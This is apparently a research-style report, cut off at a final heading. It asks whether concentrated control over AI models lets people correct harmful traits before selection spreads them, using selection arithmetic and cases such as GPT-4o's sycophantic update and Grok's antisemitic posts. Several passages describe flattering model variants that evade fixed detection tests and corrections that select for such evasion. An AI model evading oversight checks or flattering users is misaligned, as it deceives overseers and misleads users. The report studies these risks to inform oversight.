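# Whether concentrated control of AI deployment lets humans intervene faster than selection

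## What do the two sides disagree about?

Most present-day AI systems, including chatbots and coding assistants, run on models. A model is a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that a developer produces by training on a great deal of data. These numbers determine how the system behaves. Anyone who has the file can copy it exactly, or change it slightly and copy the changed version. Over time, some versions end up running on many machines and others on none. Selection is the change in how common a trait is that results when people or programs copy, use or keep systems with the trait more than systems without it. This can happen even if nobody planned the trait.

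Researchers disagree about whether humans can intervene before selection makes a harmful trait common. Some think they can, because only a few companies build the leading models and only a few supply the chips that run them. Others answer that many capable models are now free to download, and that a company cannot correct a copy it does not hold. Much of the dispute is about how fast selection works and how soon a correction reaches the copies that need it.

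### The conditions for selection

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions, none of which refers to genes or living things. Individuals must differ (variation), later individuals must resemble earlier ones (inheritance), and different kinds must spread at different rates (differential copying). Hendrycks (2023) applied these conditions to AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, using the term "retention" for inheritance.

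Suppose a company releases a writing assistant and other firms retrain the model. One makes it terse, another teaches it to write legal letters, and a third happens to produce a version that praises whatever the user has drafted. These differences are variation. There is also inheritance, because each version keeps most of what the original could do and each firm builds its next release on its last one. Users try a few versions and stay with the one they like. If people enjoy praise, the flattering version gains customers, its maker can afford to build a successor, and rivals copy the flattery. After some rounds, most writing assistants flatter users, although no one decided that they should.

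In this report, a variant is a version that differs from others in some trait it passes on. A lineage is a model and everything people have retrained, merged or distilled from it (distilling a model means training another one on its answers). A generation is one round of copying and alteration, whether that means a new release, a retraining run or an agent rewriting itself.

The example is invented, but its parts are ordinary. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) observe that developers already base their next models on their most successful ones, and that rival companies imitate them. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) describe model lineages that replicate through deployment and distillation, vary through training, and compete for computing power, capital and attention. Critics of the evolutionary argument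 accept this much. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich note that ordinary consumer goods also meet Lewontin's conditions, because products vary, descend from earlier products, and succeed or disappear depending on what customers choose.

Meeting the conditions for selection does not determine which traits will spread. A kennel that breeds only from its gentlest dogs meets them as fully as a wolf pack does, and how closely AI resembles the kennel is a separate dispute. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) counts the choices of regulators, developers and consumers among the forces that determine which models people use, ban or copy. Human intervention is therefore one of the selective forces, and it may be weaker or slower than the others.

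### Who holds the weights

A served model's weights stay with its developer, or with hosts the developer has contracted, and users reach the model over a network. An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published for download. People often call such models "open source", but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that most of these releases leave out the training data and the training pipeline. Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.AI, a model developer, produced the framework jointly.

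The weights alone are enough for most purposes. As *Beyond the Binary* (2026) explains, they hold the result of a very expensive training process, so whoever downloads them can begin where the developer left off. The usual next step is fine-tuning, which is further training on new data at a small fraction of the original cost. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used datasets unintentionally weakened a model's safety training.

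The deployer is whoever puts a model to use and decides which version runs, whether or not they built it. A hospital that runs a downloaded model on its own machines is a deployer. It decides when to change versions and may never do so, whereas the developer of a served model can change the version for everyone who uses it.

Some arrangements fall between open and closed. A developer may let customers fine-tune a served model without handing over the weights, though Tse and colleagues warn that this service can also override a model's safeguards. Developers can also open a model in stages. Z.AI first let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then widened access over the network, and finally published the full weights. A developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time but cannot take them back afterward.

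### What an intervention consists of

To correct an unwanted trait, someone has to notice it, decide what to do, reach the running copies, and keep the trait from coming back. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) uses a slightly different sequence, borrowed from cybersecurity, of preparation, monitoring, execution and follow-up. It also lists what a developer can do to a served model: block particular users, limit how often people may query the model, disable a feature, forbid certain uses, or shut the model down.

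In one of their imagined cases, a company raises the number of requests customers may send per hour. This makes it practical for the first time to build agents (programs that act over many steps without a human) on top of its model, and such agents spread quickly. Journalists then discover that somebody has used them to destabilise a small country's government. The company's security team reads the news, meets, and restores the old limit for everyone except customers such as emergency services. Finding the culprits and adding safeguards against a repeat takes several more months. The company learned of the misuse from journalists, and restoring the limit was probably the quickest step.

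Two measures describe how well an intervention went. Response time runs from the appearance of the trait to the moment the correction takes effect, including any time before anyone noticed the problem. Reach is the share of running copies that the correction changes or removes. An intervention can do well on one measure and badly on the other. A developer that replaces a served model overnight has a reach close to 100 per cent, but if the fault went unnoticed for two months, the response time is just over two months. A developer of open weights might publish a repaired version the day after a fault appears, but if only a third of deployers install it, the other deployers' copies remain uncorrected.

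In Lo and Zhao's mathematical model of humans and AI evolving together, good behaviour that humans establish by restricting deployment gradually erodes after they lift the restrictions, unless something else continues to reward it. This result comes from a model rather than from observation, but the mechanism is simple. If users liked a flattering assistant before the correction, they will probably like the next one.

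### The two positions

The case for concentrated control starts from the fact that humans still decide which AI systems to develop, approve and release. As Boudry and Friederich remark, GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making altered copies of itself. Only well-resourced organisations can afford to train the most advanced models, and running any large model requires chips that few firms make. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), which studies systems that design their own successors, grants that humans will at least initially decide which systems receive computing resources, and hence which lineages grow. Selection by users works through many separate choices, whereas the developer of a served model can change every copy in one update, so a correction can start late and still overtake selection. Published weights weaken this argument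 less than one might expect because, as Tse and colleagues acknowledge, the largest models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune. The strongest evidence against the position would be a harmful trait that spread through a served model and stayed there while its developer had every power to remove it, because control is fullest in that setting and downloaded copies could not explain the failure.

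The case against is that nobody can recall a published file. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes open-weight models as open to arbitrary modification, use without oversight and irreversible spread, and places the advanced ones only several months behind the best proprietary models. The developer cannot see how people use downloaded copies, so it may not notice a bad trait. If it does, its repair works only where deployers choose to adopt it. Anyone who prefers the old version can keep using it, and one skilled team can remove a safeguard and republish the result for people who could not have done so themselves. A fast response by the developer is then of little use, because the developer no longer decides which version runs. The strongest evidence against this position would be a case where deployers of a widely downloaded model with a bad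 trait moved to something better on their own, so that within weeks few running copies had the trait, even though the old file was still available.

Tse and colleagues support the well-established point that a developer cannot retract weights once they are released, but they do not conclude that selection will therefore outrun human correction, a claim that needs separate evidence. Their framework leaves out the risk of losing control of AI because, they say, no substantial evidence shows that open weights worsen it more than proprietary release does.

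Both sides want humans to control the copying of AI systems, but they disagree about how securely humans control it now and how much time is left. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI systems that copied themselves and competed without human supervision could gravely endanger society. *Evolvable AI*, by the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, contrasts a breeder scenario, where humans set the criteria and control copying, with an ecosystem scenario, where they do not. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the three recommend that the reproduction of AI systems stay under "absolute and complete" centralised human control. When Boudry objected in 2026 that they had overstated how close the danger was, they appealed to precaution in *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026), arguing that with stakes this high, one should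 not wait until the risk is plainly imminent.

### Concentrated where?

"Concentration" can refer to developers, to chip suppliers or to deployers, and arguments on both sides slide between them.

If there are few developers, few organisations decide what new leading models are like when they first appear. However, a developer can reliably correct a model only while it keeps control of the weights. Tse and colleagues describe a situation in which a small number of open models underlie a large share of applications, so a flaw in one model appears wherever that model is used, and no single party can repair every copy. The number of developers can also change. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* explains why high costs keep it low, but adds in a footnote that newcomers such as the Chinese company DeepSeek had recently matched the state of the art more cheaply.

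A small number of chip suppliers affects how much computing capacity exists and who can buy it. But the same chip can run the flattering assistant or the corrected one equally well, and the firm that sold it does not ordinarily choose which. Control over chips therefore affects how large the whole population of AI systems can grow much more directly than it affects which variants displace others. O'Brien and colleagues treat computing power as a "complementary node" of oversight, alongside the developer's control over access.

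Deployers have the most influence over how many running copies a correction reaches, because they decide which version runs. If ten companies ran nearly all the copies of an open-weight model, someone could arrange a correction by contacting those ten, even though the file was public. Having only three laboratories train every model and one firm make every chip would not help much if a million organisations each ran their own copies. People who argue that control is concentrated usually cite evidence about developers and chips.

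### Where the worry about speed comes from

The fear that humans might be too slow draws heavily on Hendrycks's 2023 paper, which argued that absolute time matters less to evolution than the number of generations. A human generation takes decades, but Hendrycks wrote that several AI generations might fit into a matter of minutes, and millions or billions into a human lifetime. In *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI* (2023), an opinion piece for Time magazine, Hendrycks compared AI with fruit flies, in which scientists have observed meaningful evolutionary change in fewer than ten generations. AI systems could change even faster because they are not limited by biology.

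These are conjectures. The lines about minutes and billions come from a story that the paper labels fictional and speculative. Later in the paper, Hendrycks argues directly that because software can alter its own code and copy itself perfectly, it might achieve in hours what takes biological evolution hundreds of thousands of years. His argument is based on what computers can do, and no one had timed a population of AI systems to test it.

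How fast selection acts depends heavily on what counts as a generation. If a lineage produces a new version every three months, ten generations take two and a half years. With nightly retraining they take ten days, and for an agent that rewrites itself every minute they take ten minutes. Selection also requires something to keep some versions and drop others. Where human users do that, the pace depends on how soon they notice a difference and switch. Easy copying lets a bad variant spread, but it also lets a developer send a repair to the copies it can reach. Working out how quickly a correction must come requires knowing how strongly each generation favours an unwanted trait, as well as how many generations pass.

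## How fast does selection act, and what must an intervention do to beat it?

Biologists measure how strongly selection favours one variant over another by tracking the ratio of their numbers over time. The same arithmetic works for AI systems. Researchers can use an estimate of the selection advantage to calculate how long an unwanted trait takes to become common, and therefore how often people need to correct it.

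### Two variants in competition

Take two versions of a writing assistant, one of which flatters its users. Suppose the number of running copies of each grows exponentially, the flattering version at a rate of r₁ per week and the plain version at r₂. The odds of the flattering version are its number of copies divided by the number of plain ones. If those odds start at z, after t weeks they have become z × e^((r₁ − r₂) × t). Taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line:

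ln(odds) = ln(z) + s × t, where s = r₁ − r₂

The slope s is the selection advantage. *Spatial competition constrains resistance to targeted cancer therapy* derives this line for two competing cell populations, assuming that both grow exponentially and do not interact. Because s is a rate, its value depends on the unit of time, as *On measuring selection in experimental evolution* makes clear. An advantage of 0.1 per week is more than four times as strong as 0.1 per month.

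The two versions are equally common when the odds reach 1, which happens after ln(1/z)/s weeks. The growth rates affect this time only through their difference. If a new supply of chips doubles the number of copies of both versions, the odds don't change.

At s = 0.1 per week, a variant that starts as one copy in a thousand takes 69 weeks to reach half of all copies, and its share stays below a tenth for the first 47 weeks. Going from 0.1 to 1 per cent takes about as long as going from 10 to 50 per cent, but hardly anyone would notice the earlier change. *Incorporating genetic selection into individual‐based models of malaria and other infectious diseases* makes the same point about advantageous parasite genes, which spend most of their rise at low frequencies.

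This slow start gives humans time, but much of it passes before they know there is a problem. If people first notice the flattering assistant when it has 5 per cent of the market, 40 weeks have gone by at s = 0.1, and 29 remain before it reaches half. At s = 0.4, a little over seven weeks remain. Better monitoring gives people more time without changing selection. If they spot the assistant at 1 per cent, they have 46 weeks at s = 0.1 and 11 at s = 0.4.

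Epidemiologists already use the straight line to track new coronavirus variants. *The Canadian VirusSeq Data Portal and Duotang* describes a tool that plots the logarithm of each variant's frequency relative to a reference variant and estimates the selection coefficient from the slope. At s = 0.1 per day, a variant rises from 10 to 90 per cent in 44 days. Anyone who could count the copies of two AI variants on a few dates could make the same plot and project the unwanted variant's takeover while it was still in the minority.

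The projection holds only while s stays constant. The malaria paper calls this an important assumption, and for AI products it could fail in obvious ways. Flattery may stop attracting customers once every assistant flatters, which would flatten the line. The line may also steepen if a popular assistant attracts software makers who build on it.

### Selection and transmission

Counting two fixed variants leaves out something that developers do all the time, which is to change a system's traits between one version and the next. The Price equation, named after George Price, covers both kinds of change. For any trait that one can express as a number, it reads:

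change in the average trait = Cov(w, g) + E[w × (g′ − g)]

Here g is one system's trait, for instance 1 if it flatters and 0 if it does not. The number w is how many successors that system leaves, divided by the population average, and g′ is the average trait among those successors. Cov stands for covariance and E for the average over the population.

The covariance is the selection term, which is positive when systems with more of the trait leave more successors. The other part is the transmission term, which *The genetical theory of multilevel selection* explains as the change that occurs because offspring do not perfectly resemble their parents. *Studying Language Change Using Price Equation and Pólya-urn Dynamics* applies the equation to language and notes that it also holds for learning and culture.

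Suppose 10 per cent of assistants flatter, and that in one generation each flattering assistant leaves 1.2 successors while each plain one leaves 1. Selection alone raises the flattering share to 11.8 per cent. If developers retrain the flattering lineages during the same generation and make a third of their successors plain, this removes 3.9 percentage points and leaves the share at 7.8 per cent, even though users still prefer flattery.

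A developer can change either term of the Price equation. Shutting down flattering copies, or limiting how often people may query them, reduces the number of successors they leave and so changes the selection term. Retraining keeps the copies deployed but alters what they pass on, which changes the transmission term. The equation doesn't determine in advance which term is larger, as *Price's equation made clear* observes, so this has to be measured.

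Classical theory often sets transmission aside. If offspring are exact copies of their parents, the transmission term is zero, and applying the equation to fitness (the rate of reproduction) gives a version of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. Average fitness then rises each generation by the variance in fitness divided by its mean, so selection works fastest where systems differ most in how well they reproduce. Mutation usually lowers fitness slightly in living things. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* argues that AI systems are far from exact copying, because a system that designs its successor may produce something with little in common with itself after one generation. In the paper's simplest example, each program can design only one successor. Selection then has no effect, and fitness can fall to zero if the designs get worse.

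In that paper's model, humans allocate computing power but do not control what a program designs. A developer who retrains a model today controls transmission directly. If AI systems come to design their own successors, the developer will lose much of that control and be left with choosing which successors to run.

Transmission can also make a trait common without one variant displacing another. If every developer retrains on users' approval, all assistants may become more flattering at once. Users' preferences drive this change, but it isn't selection in the strict sense, and the formula ln(1/z)/s doesn't estimate how long it takes. Because all the assistants change together, there is also no rare variant to spot early.

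### From generations to years

Lo and Zhao's model of humans and AI evolving together extends the straight-line result to lineages whose growth varies from one generation to the next. In some generations, a shock such as a failure of shared infrastructure hits every copy in a lineage. A lineage's growth rate is therefore the expected logarithm of the factor by which it grows per generation.

Lemma B.1, in an appendix to the paper, shows that the logarithm of the ratio between two such populations, divided by the number of generations, converges to the difference between their growth rates. If the fastest-growing variant starts at a fraction z of a rival's size, the expected number of generations before it catches up is at least ln(1/z) divided by that difference. This is a minimum because the populations change in jumps, so the faster-growing variant may pass its rival instead of exactly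 matching it, which makes the average distance it must cover slightly longer.

Lo and Zhao define a generation as one cycle of training and deployment, which they put at three months to a year. When they simulated what happens after humans stop restricting deployment, the median time for the mix of variants to come close to its long-run state ranged from 600 to 2,200 generations, which is 150 to 550 years even at three months per generation. The average share of behaviour that benefits humans was heading for values between 0.20 and 0.48, but it stayed at 0.87 or higher over the first 50 generations, so an observer during that time would have had little reason for alarm.

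Selection acts faster when the advantage is larger. In one case in the same paper, benefiting humans reduces a system's growth by 5 per cent in each normal cycle, and humans do nothing to favour the systems that benefit them. After 50 generations, the ratio of fully helpful systems to purely self-directed ones falls to about 8 per cent of its starting value. That takes twelve and a half years if each generation lasts three months. Lo and Zhao caution that the parameters are hard to estimate and that their results are theoretical conditions, not forecasts.

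Learning and deliberate redesign can greatly shorten these times. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares three ways a population might adjust after its environment changes. In the model, each individual takes one of two actions, and each action succeeds in only one of two states of the environment. Individuals whose action fails leave no offspring. The population grows fastest in the long run when the share of individuals taking each action matches the probability of the state in which that action succeeds.

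In the numerical example, the probability of one state jumps permanently from 0.40 to 0.60. One individual in 10,000 already behaves in the new best way, and the rest behave in the old way. Lo and Zhao measure maladaptation by growth regret, the expected logarithmic growth a population loses per generation by not behaving in the best available way. They count the generations until growth regret falls to 1 per cent of its initial value.

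Under Darwinian evolution, behaviour never changes within a lineage, and the population adapts only as the well-adapted minority outgrows the rest. Under Lamarckian evolution, the rest also learn, closing a tenth of the remaining gap to the best behaviour in each generation and passing the improvement on. Agent-directed evolution adds search. The agent first generates an altered version of its own behaviour that closes a random fraction of the gap, up to half, and then learns as before. The table gives the average over 200,000 simulated histories, converted to calendar time for two generation lengths.

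| Mechanism | Generations | If a generation is a week | If a generation is a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | 145 | 2.8 years | 12 years |
| Lamarckian | 22 | 5 months | 1.8 years |
| Agent-directed | 6.2 | 6 weeks | 6 months |

The adapted minority needs most of the 145 generations just to draw level with the majority. Its advantage, s, is about 0.081 per generation, so the formula ln(1/z)/s gives a delay of 114 generations, which Lo and Zhao call the seed penalty. Learning removes this delay because the majority can improve without being replaced.

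These figures generously assume that every altered version moves in the right direction and that an external evaluator always knows which is best (an evaluator with the wrong target is a separate case). The model has no mutation. Learning beats selection in the long run only if it closes more than 7.8 per cent of the gap per generation, and the assumed 10 per cent is only slightly higher. This threshold matters less than it seems when the adapted minority starts out so rare, since learning at 5 per cent would still reach the target in about 45 generations. Trying ten altered versions per generation instead of one cuts the time only from 6.2 generations to 3.9, because no single version can close more than half the gap.

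Müller, Steels and Szathmáry expect AI evolution to be faster than biological evolution for much the same reasons. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, AI systems can inherit acquired traits and improve by design, without waiting for useful random mutations. Lo and Zhao's example supports the direction of this argument and gives a rough size for the effect, since going from Darwinian to agent-directed evolution cuts the number of generations by a factor of about 23. Hendrycks's conjecture about evolution within hours would need a far larger speedup, most of which would have to come from very short generations.

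Whoever is correcting the systems can use the same mechanisms. A developer that retrains a served model does not have to wait for a corrected minority to grow from one in 10,000. So rapid change through learning and design is dangerous mainly where people other than the corrector do the retraining.

All these calculations also concern traits that already exist or lie a short, known distance away, such as flattery. A drive for dominance may not be one of them. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, argues that a desire for self-preservation or dominance would have to come from direct programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. With nightly retraining, a thousand generations take less than three years, so this argument is reassuring only if generations are long. In their reply to Boudry, Müller and colleagues wrote that any speculation on the timescale deserves "restrained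 confidence", because AI developers disclose so little and progress may speed up further progress. The same caution applies to their own sense of urgency.

### How often a correction must come

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, object that the distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios will be hard to use in governance until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. One such threshold could be based on the selection advantage. The illustration below uses invented numbers and leaves out much that would matter in practice.

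Suppose an unwanted variant is still rare and gains on its rivals at rate s. Every T weeks, somebody carries out a correction that removes a fraction c of its copies, whether by deleting them or by replacing them with a repaired version. Between corrections the odds grow by a factor of e^(sT). The correction then multiplies them by 1 − c. Over a full cycle the odds shrink if the product of these two factors is less than 1, and taking logarithms gives the condition for keeping the variant rare:

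s × T < ln(1/(1 − c))

The fraction c is the reach of each correction. The table shows the largest advantage that each of three policies can withstand, and how fast the variant's odds would double at that advantage without intervention.

| Copies removed each time | Weeks between corrections | Largest tolerable s per week | Doubling time of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4 | 1.15 | 4 days |
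| 30% | 4 | 0.089 | 8 weeks |
| 30% | 26 | 0.014 | 1 year |

A developer that updates a served model once a month might resemble the top row, and can hold back a variant whose odds would otherwise grow a hundredfold between updates. The lower rows are closer to a developer of open weights that publishes repaired versions, which three in ten deployers install. If this developer publishes repairs monthly, it can hold back a variant whose odds double every two months or more slowly. If it publishes only two repairs a year, it can hold back a variant only if the odds take about a year or longer to double.

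The trade-off between speed and reach depends on how high reach already is. When reach (c) is low, ln(1/(1 − c)) is close to c, so a correction that reaches half as many copies has to come about twice as often. When reach is already high, the missed copies matter most. Going from 90 to 99 per cent cuts the number of missed copies by a factor of ten, which doubles the advantage that a policy can tolerate, as does making corrections twice as frequent.

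A single correction can also be measured by how many weeks it sets the variant back. At s = 0.1 per week, removing 99 per cent of the copies sets it back 46 weeks, and removing 30 per cent sets it back less than four.

The response time is separate from the interval T, because the variant grows unchecked until someone notices it and first acts. Eight weeks of unchecked growth multiplies the variant's odds by 1.4 at s = 0.04 and by about 25 at s = 0.4. A delay that hardly matters for a slow variant can give a fast one a sizeable share of the market, and the assumption that the variant is rare then no longer holds.

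### Copies that no correction reaches

The condition also assumes that each correction is equally likely to remove any copy of the variant. Removing a random 30 per cent of copies every month works well against a slow variant, because a copy that survives one correction will probably be removed by a later one. But if the same three deployers in ten install every repair and the other seven never install any, no correction will remove the copies run by those seven, however often corrections are issued.

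The simplest way to allow for this is to divide the population into a sector that corrections reach and one that they do not. The original formula still applies in the second sector. A variant that starts with 0.1 per cent of the copies there reaches half of them after 6.9/s weeks, which is about 173 weeks at s = 0.04 and 17 weeks at s = 0.4. The developer's speed in the first sector does not affect either figure.

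The tenfold difference between those times comes entirely from s. In three years and four months, customers could complain, better models could appear and governments could pass laws, but four months might pass before anyone agreed on what the problem was. Theory can't determine which value of s is closer to the truth, so it has to be estimated from usage data. It may also turn out to be negative, if deployers leave the unwanted variant on their own.

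Central control can still limit the share of all copies exposed to the trait. If the unreachable sector runs a fifth of all copies and the trait disappears elsewhere, the trait can reach at most a fifth of the total. That limit holds only while the sector's share doesn't grow. If users like the trait, they may leave the corrected assistants for uncorrected ones, and the same preference that spreads the trait within the sector would then also make the sector grow.

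The trait can also keep re-entering the corrected sector from the uncorrected one, for instance when a company switches from a corrected model to a downloaded version and brings it into a shared service. Suppose that s is 0.4 per week and that, just after each four-weekly correction, newcomers with the trait arrive in the corrected sector, equal to 1 per cent of its copies. If each correction removes 99 per cent of the unwanted copies, their share rises from about 1 per cent just after a correction to about 5 per cent just before the next. The trait never disappears, but it stays uncommon for as long as the corrections continue. If each correction removes only 30 per cent, the trait takes over the corrected sector too. Fast and thorough control is therefore useful even when part of the population lies beyond it.

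### Control that favours resistance

So far the copies that escape correction have escaped by luck or because of who runs them. They may also have a trait that helps them escape, in which case correction selects for that trait. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue this in *Evolvable AI*. In a passage that Boudry quotes, they write that imperfect containment of an evolving organism is "bound to undermine its own efficiency", because it puts the strongest selection pressure on getting around the control. They compare it with antibiotics, whose widespread use makes resistant bacteria common. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research also compares it with pests evolving resistance to pesticides.

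The trait need not involve any intention to escape. Suppose a developer tests each version of an assistant for flattery with a fixed set of short questions and withdraws the versions that fail. A version that flatters only in long conversations passes. If the developer builds the next release on it, that release probably behaves the same way. After several rounds, most of the flattering assistants that remain are ones the questions do not detect, and the developer's test results look excellent. A software package that switches off automatic updates by default would have a similar advantage, since every copy carries the setting.

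The race condition also gives a measure of this pressure. A correction that removes a fraction c of the detectable copies every T weeks slows their average growth by ln(1/(1 − c))/T per week, while undetectable copies lose nothing. This rate is the largest s the policy can withstand, and here it is also the selection advantage of undetectable copies over detectable ones. For a policy that removes 99 per cent every four weeks, it is 1.15 per week. Even if only one flattering copy in a million were undetectable at first, undetectable copies would make up half of those remaining after 12 weeks. With 30 per cent removed every four weeks, this would take about three years.

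In this arithmetic, the stricter policy removes far more of the detectable flattering copies, and the undetectable version gains on the plain assistants at the same rate under either policy, so the result does not favor weaker control. The undetectable version may also attract fewer users because it flatters only in long conversations. It would then grow more slowly, and would gain on the detectable version only where corrections reduce the detectable version's growth by more than the loss of users reduces its own.

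Medicine offers evidence that forceful treatment can make resistance worse. In the animal experiments of *Aggressive Chemotherapy and the Selection of Drug Resistant Pathogens*, higher drug pressure led to larger populations of resistant parasites, which were also more likely to spread to new hosts. Lighter treatment managed resistance better. Something similar could plausibly happen with AI in a market where many people want flattery. If a developer withdrew a flattering assistant, its users would look for another and move to the only ones left, those whose flattery the developer cannot detect.

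The medical finding applies where resistant parasites are already present, and even then the best response varies. *How to Use a Chemotherapeutic Agent* reports that experience in agriculture suggests chemicals stay effective for longer when farmers use them to contain pests instead of trying to eradicate them. Its analysis of treating patients finds some situations in which containment may help and others in which standard treatment, even when it fails, takes longer to fail than containment would. The same choice arises for AI models when corrections will always miss some copies. A developer that can replace every copy of a served model doesn't face it, because no copies survive for selection to act on.

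Bacteria also differ from AI products in how their opponents can respond. A developer can study the versions that passed its test, work out why they passed, and write a different test before the next round. Boudry's answer is similar. He accepts that AI systems reproducing on their own in the wild would probably be very hard to eliminate, and that trying to eliminate them would select for evasion, but he considers a continuing arms race more likely than permanent defeat. Some computer viruses alter their own code to avoid detection, yet defenders have usually updated their protection long before every computer was infected, and there has been no true catastrophe in decades. Boudry thinks the threat would become existential only if a rogue system improved itself so fast that it won before anyone could respond.

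Defenders against computer viruses have met the race condition by keeping T short enough, and c high enough, for the viruses they faced. Hardly any computer owner wants a virus, so owners install the repair once they hear of it. Developers of AI models may lack this advantage, because a deployer whose customers enjoy a flattering assistant has a reason to refuse a repair that makes it less flattering.

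## How quickly have developers corrected models that only they serve?

Conditions for central control are best when only the developer serves a model, because copies outside its control can't be the reason a correction is late. Since 2025, developers have published accounts of a few failures in enough detail to show separately how long the company took to notice the fault, decide what to do, and put the correction into effect.

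### OpenAI's flattering update

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness over the following year. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the April 2025 update went wrong. The updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

In the last stage of training, the model writes answers to sample requests. A set of reward signals scores each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure different things, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, so their relative weights shape how the model behaves. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also tried to make better use of fresher data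 and the model's memory of each user. Each change looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. In the company's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. The users' ratings probably made this worse, because people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer.

OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. It generally did well on automated tests with example requests. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it. An A/B test is a small round of selection, so a trait that people enjoy will tend to pass. None of the release tests measured flattery, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time. The only warning came from expert testers, who talk to each new model before launch.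 Some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed this against the good test results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI watched usage and feedback over the weekend and had recognised the problem by Sunday. Late that night it reduced the flattery without retraining the model, by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. Free users had the old version back by Tuesday morning, and The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported that paying users would follow later that day. The correction took about five days from the start of the rollout, including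 three before OpenAI recognised the problem.

The fault had spread even faster than OpenAI removed it. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and the rollout took about a day. A rare variant that spread only through users' choices would have taken months to become that common, even with a selection advantage of 0.4 per week. Central control sped up the correction, but it also exposed a huge number of people to a bad trait before any of them could reject it.

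### Grok's sixteen hours

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to people who mention it in posts on the social network X. In July 2025 it began posting antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. The Dutch-language page *Groks instructies* reproduces xAI's account, which says the fault began at about 11 PM Pacific time on 7 July, when a software update started adding outdated instructions to those Grok already received. Staff noticed bad responses the next morning and began investigating, and the company switched Grok off on X at 3:13 PM that day. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) likewise reports that the update was live for 16 hours.

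The underlying model had not changed. xAI removed parts of the instructions, compared the results, and traced the problem to three lines. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. The other two told it to match the tone of the post it was answering and to reply "just like a human". With these lines in place, Grok tended to go along with whatever a thread already contained, including hate speech. xAI deleted the added block, then replayed the posts that had triggered the bad answers to confirm that the problem was gone.

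Grok's answers on X are public, so many people can see a fault as soon as it appears. In a 9 July statement reported by CBS News, xAI credited "the millions of users on X" with helping it find problems quickly. Conversations with most chatbots are private, so a user who gets a strange answer cannot easily tell whether others are getting strange answers too.

The fault may have begun before the 7 July update, the only cause xAI gives in its statement. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI had already edited Grok's published instructions over the weekend of 4 July, telling it not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". The antisemitic posts followed. If the edit contributed to them, xAI took days to respond rather than 16 hours.

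New instructions also cannot repair everything. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) includes a 12 July post in which Musk said he had spent several hours on the system prompt without solving the problem. He blamed "garbage" in the foundation model, the trained network underneath, and expected the next one to be much better. Three days later, the programmer Willison (2025) quoted xAI on two more faults in Grok 4, the newest version. When people asked for its surname, it searched the web and picked up a joke in which it had called itself "MechaHitler". When they asked for its opinion, it looked up what Musk or xAI had said. xAI adjusted the prompts again. A developer can change a served model's instructions within hours, but a trait from training may last until a better model replaces it.

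### Users who wanted the old model back

In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, a model only it served, from ChatGPT. Users protested so strongly that the company brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) says that some users had become attached to the model, which had a reputation for pleasing people. OpenAI (2026) gives a milder explanation, that some subscribers had told it they needed more time to move their work to a newer model and preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth".

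OpenAI treated the removal of GPT-4o as the replacement of an old product and had already withdrawn the most flattering version in April, so this was not a second attempt to fix the same fault. It still tests how firmly a developer can insist on a change that its customers dislike. Removing the model was technically simple, but OpenAI did not achieve a lasting removal until 13 February 2026, about six months after its first attempt.

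By then, OpenAI said, only 0.1 per cent of users chose GPT-4o on a given day. The figure probably understates demand, since only subscribers had regained access to the model. Even if ChatGPT had no more users than in April 2025, 0.1 per cent could mean several hundred thousand people. OpenAI had also made the change easier to accept by using feedback about GPT-4o to shape the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and by letting users set how warm or enthusiastic ChatGPT should be. Warmth and flattery are different traits, so these changes don't show that the April fault returned. Still, users who had no access to the weights got a model restored, and some of its appeal carried over into its successors, by complaining to OpenAI.

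Even the final removal was partial. OpenAI also controlled the API, the interface that other companies' software uses to access its models, and its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* (2026) confirms that GPT-4o remained available there.

### The slowest step

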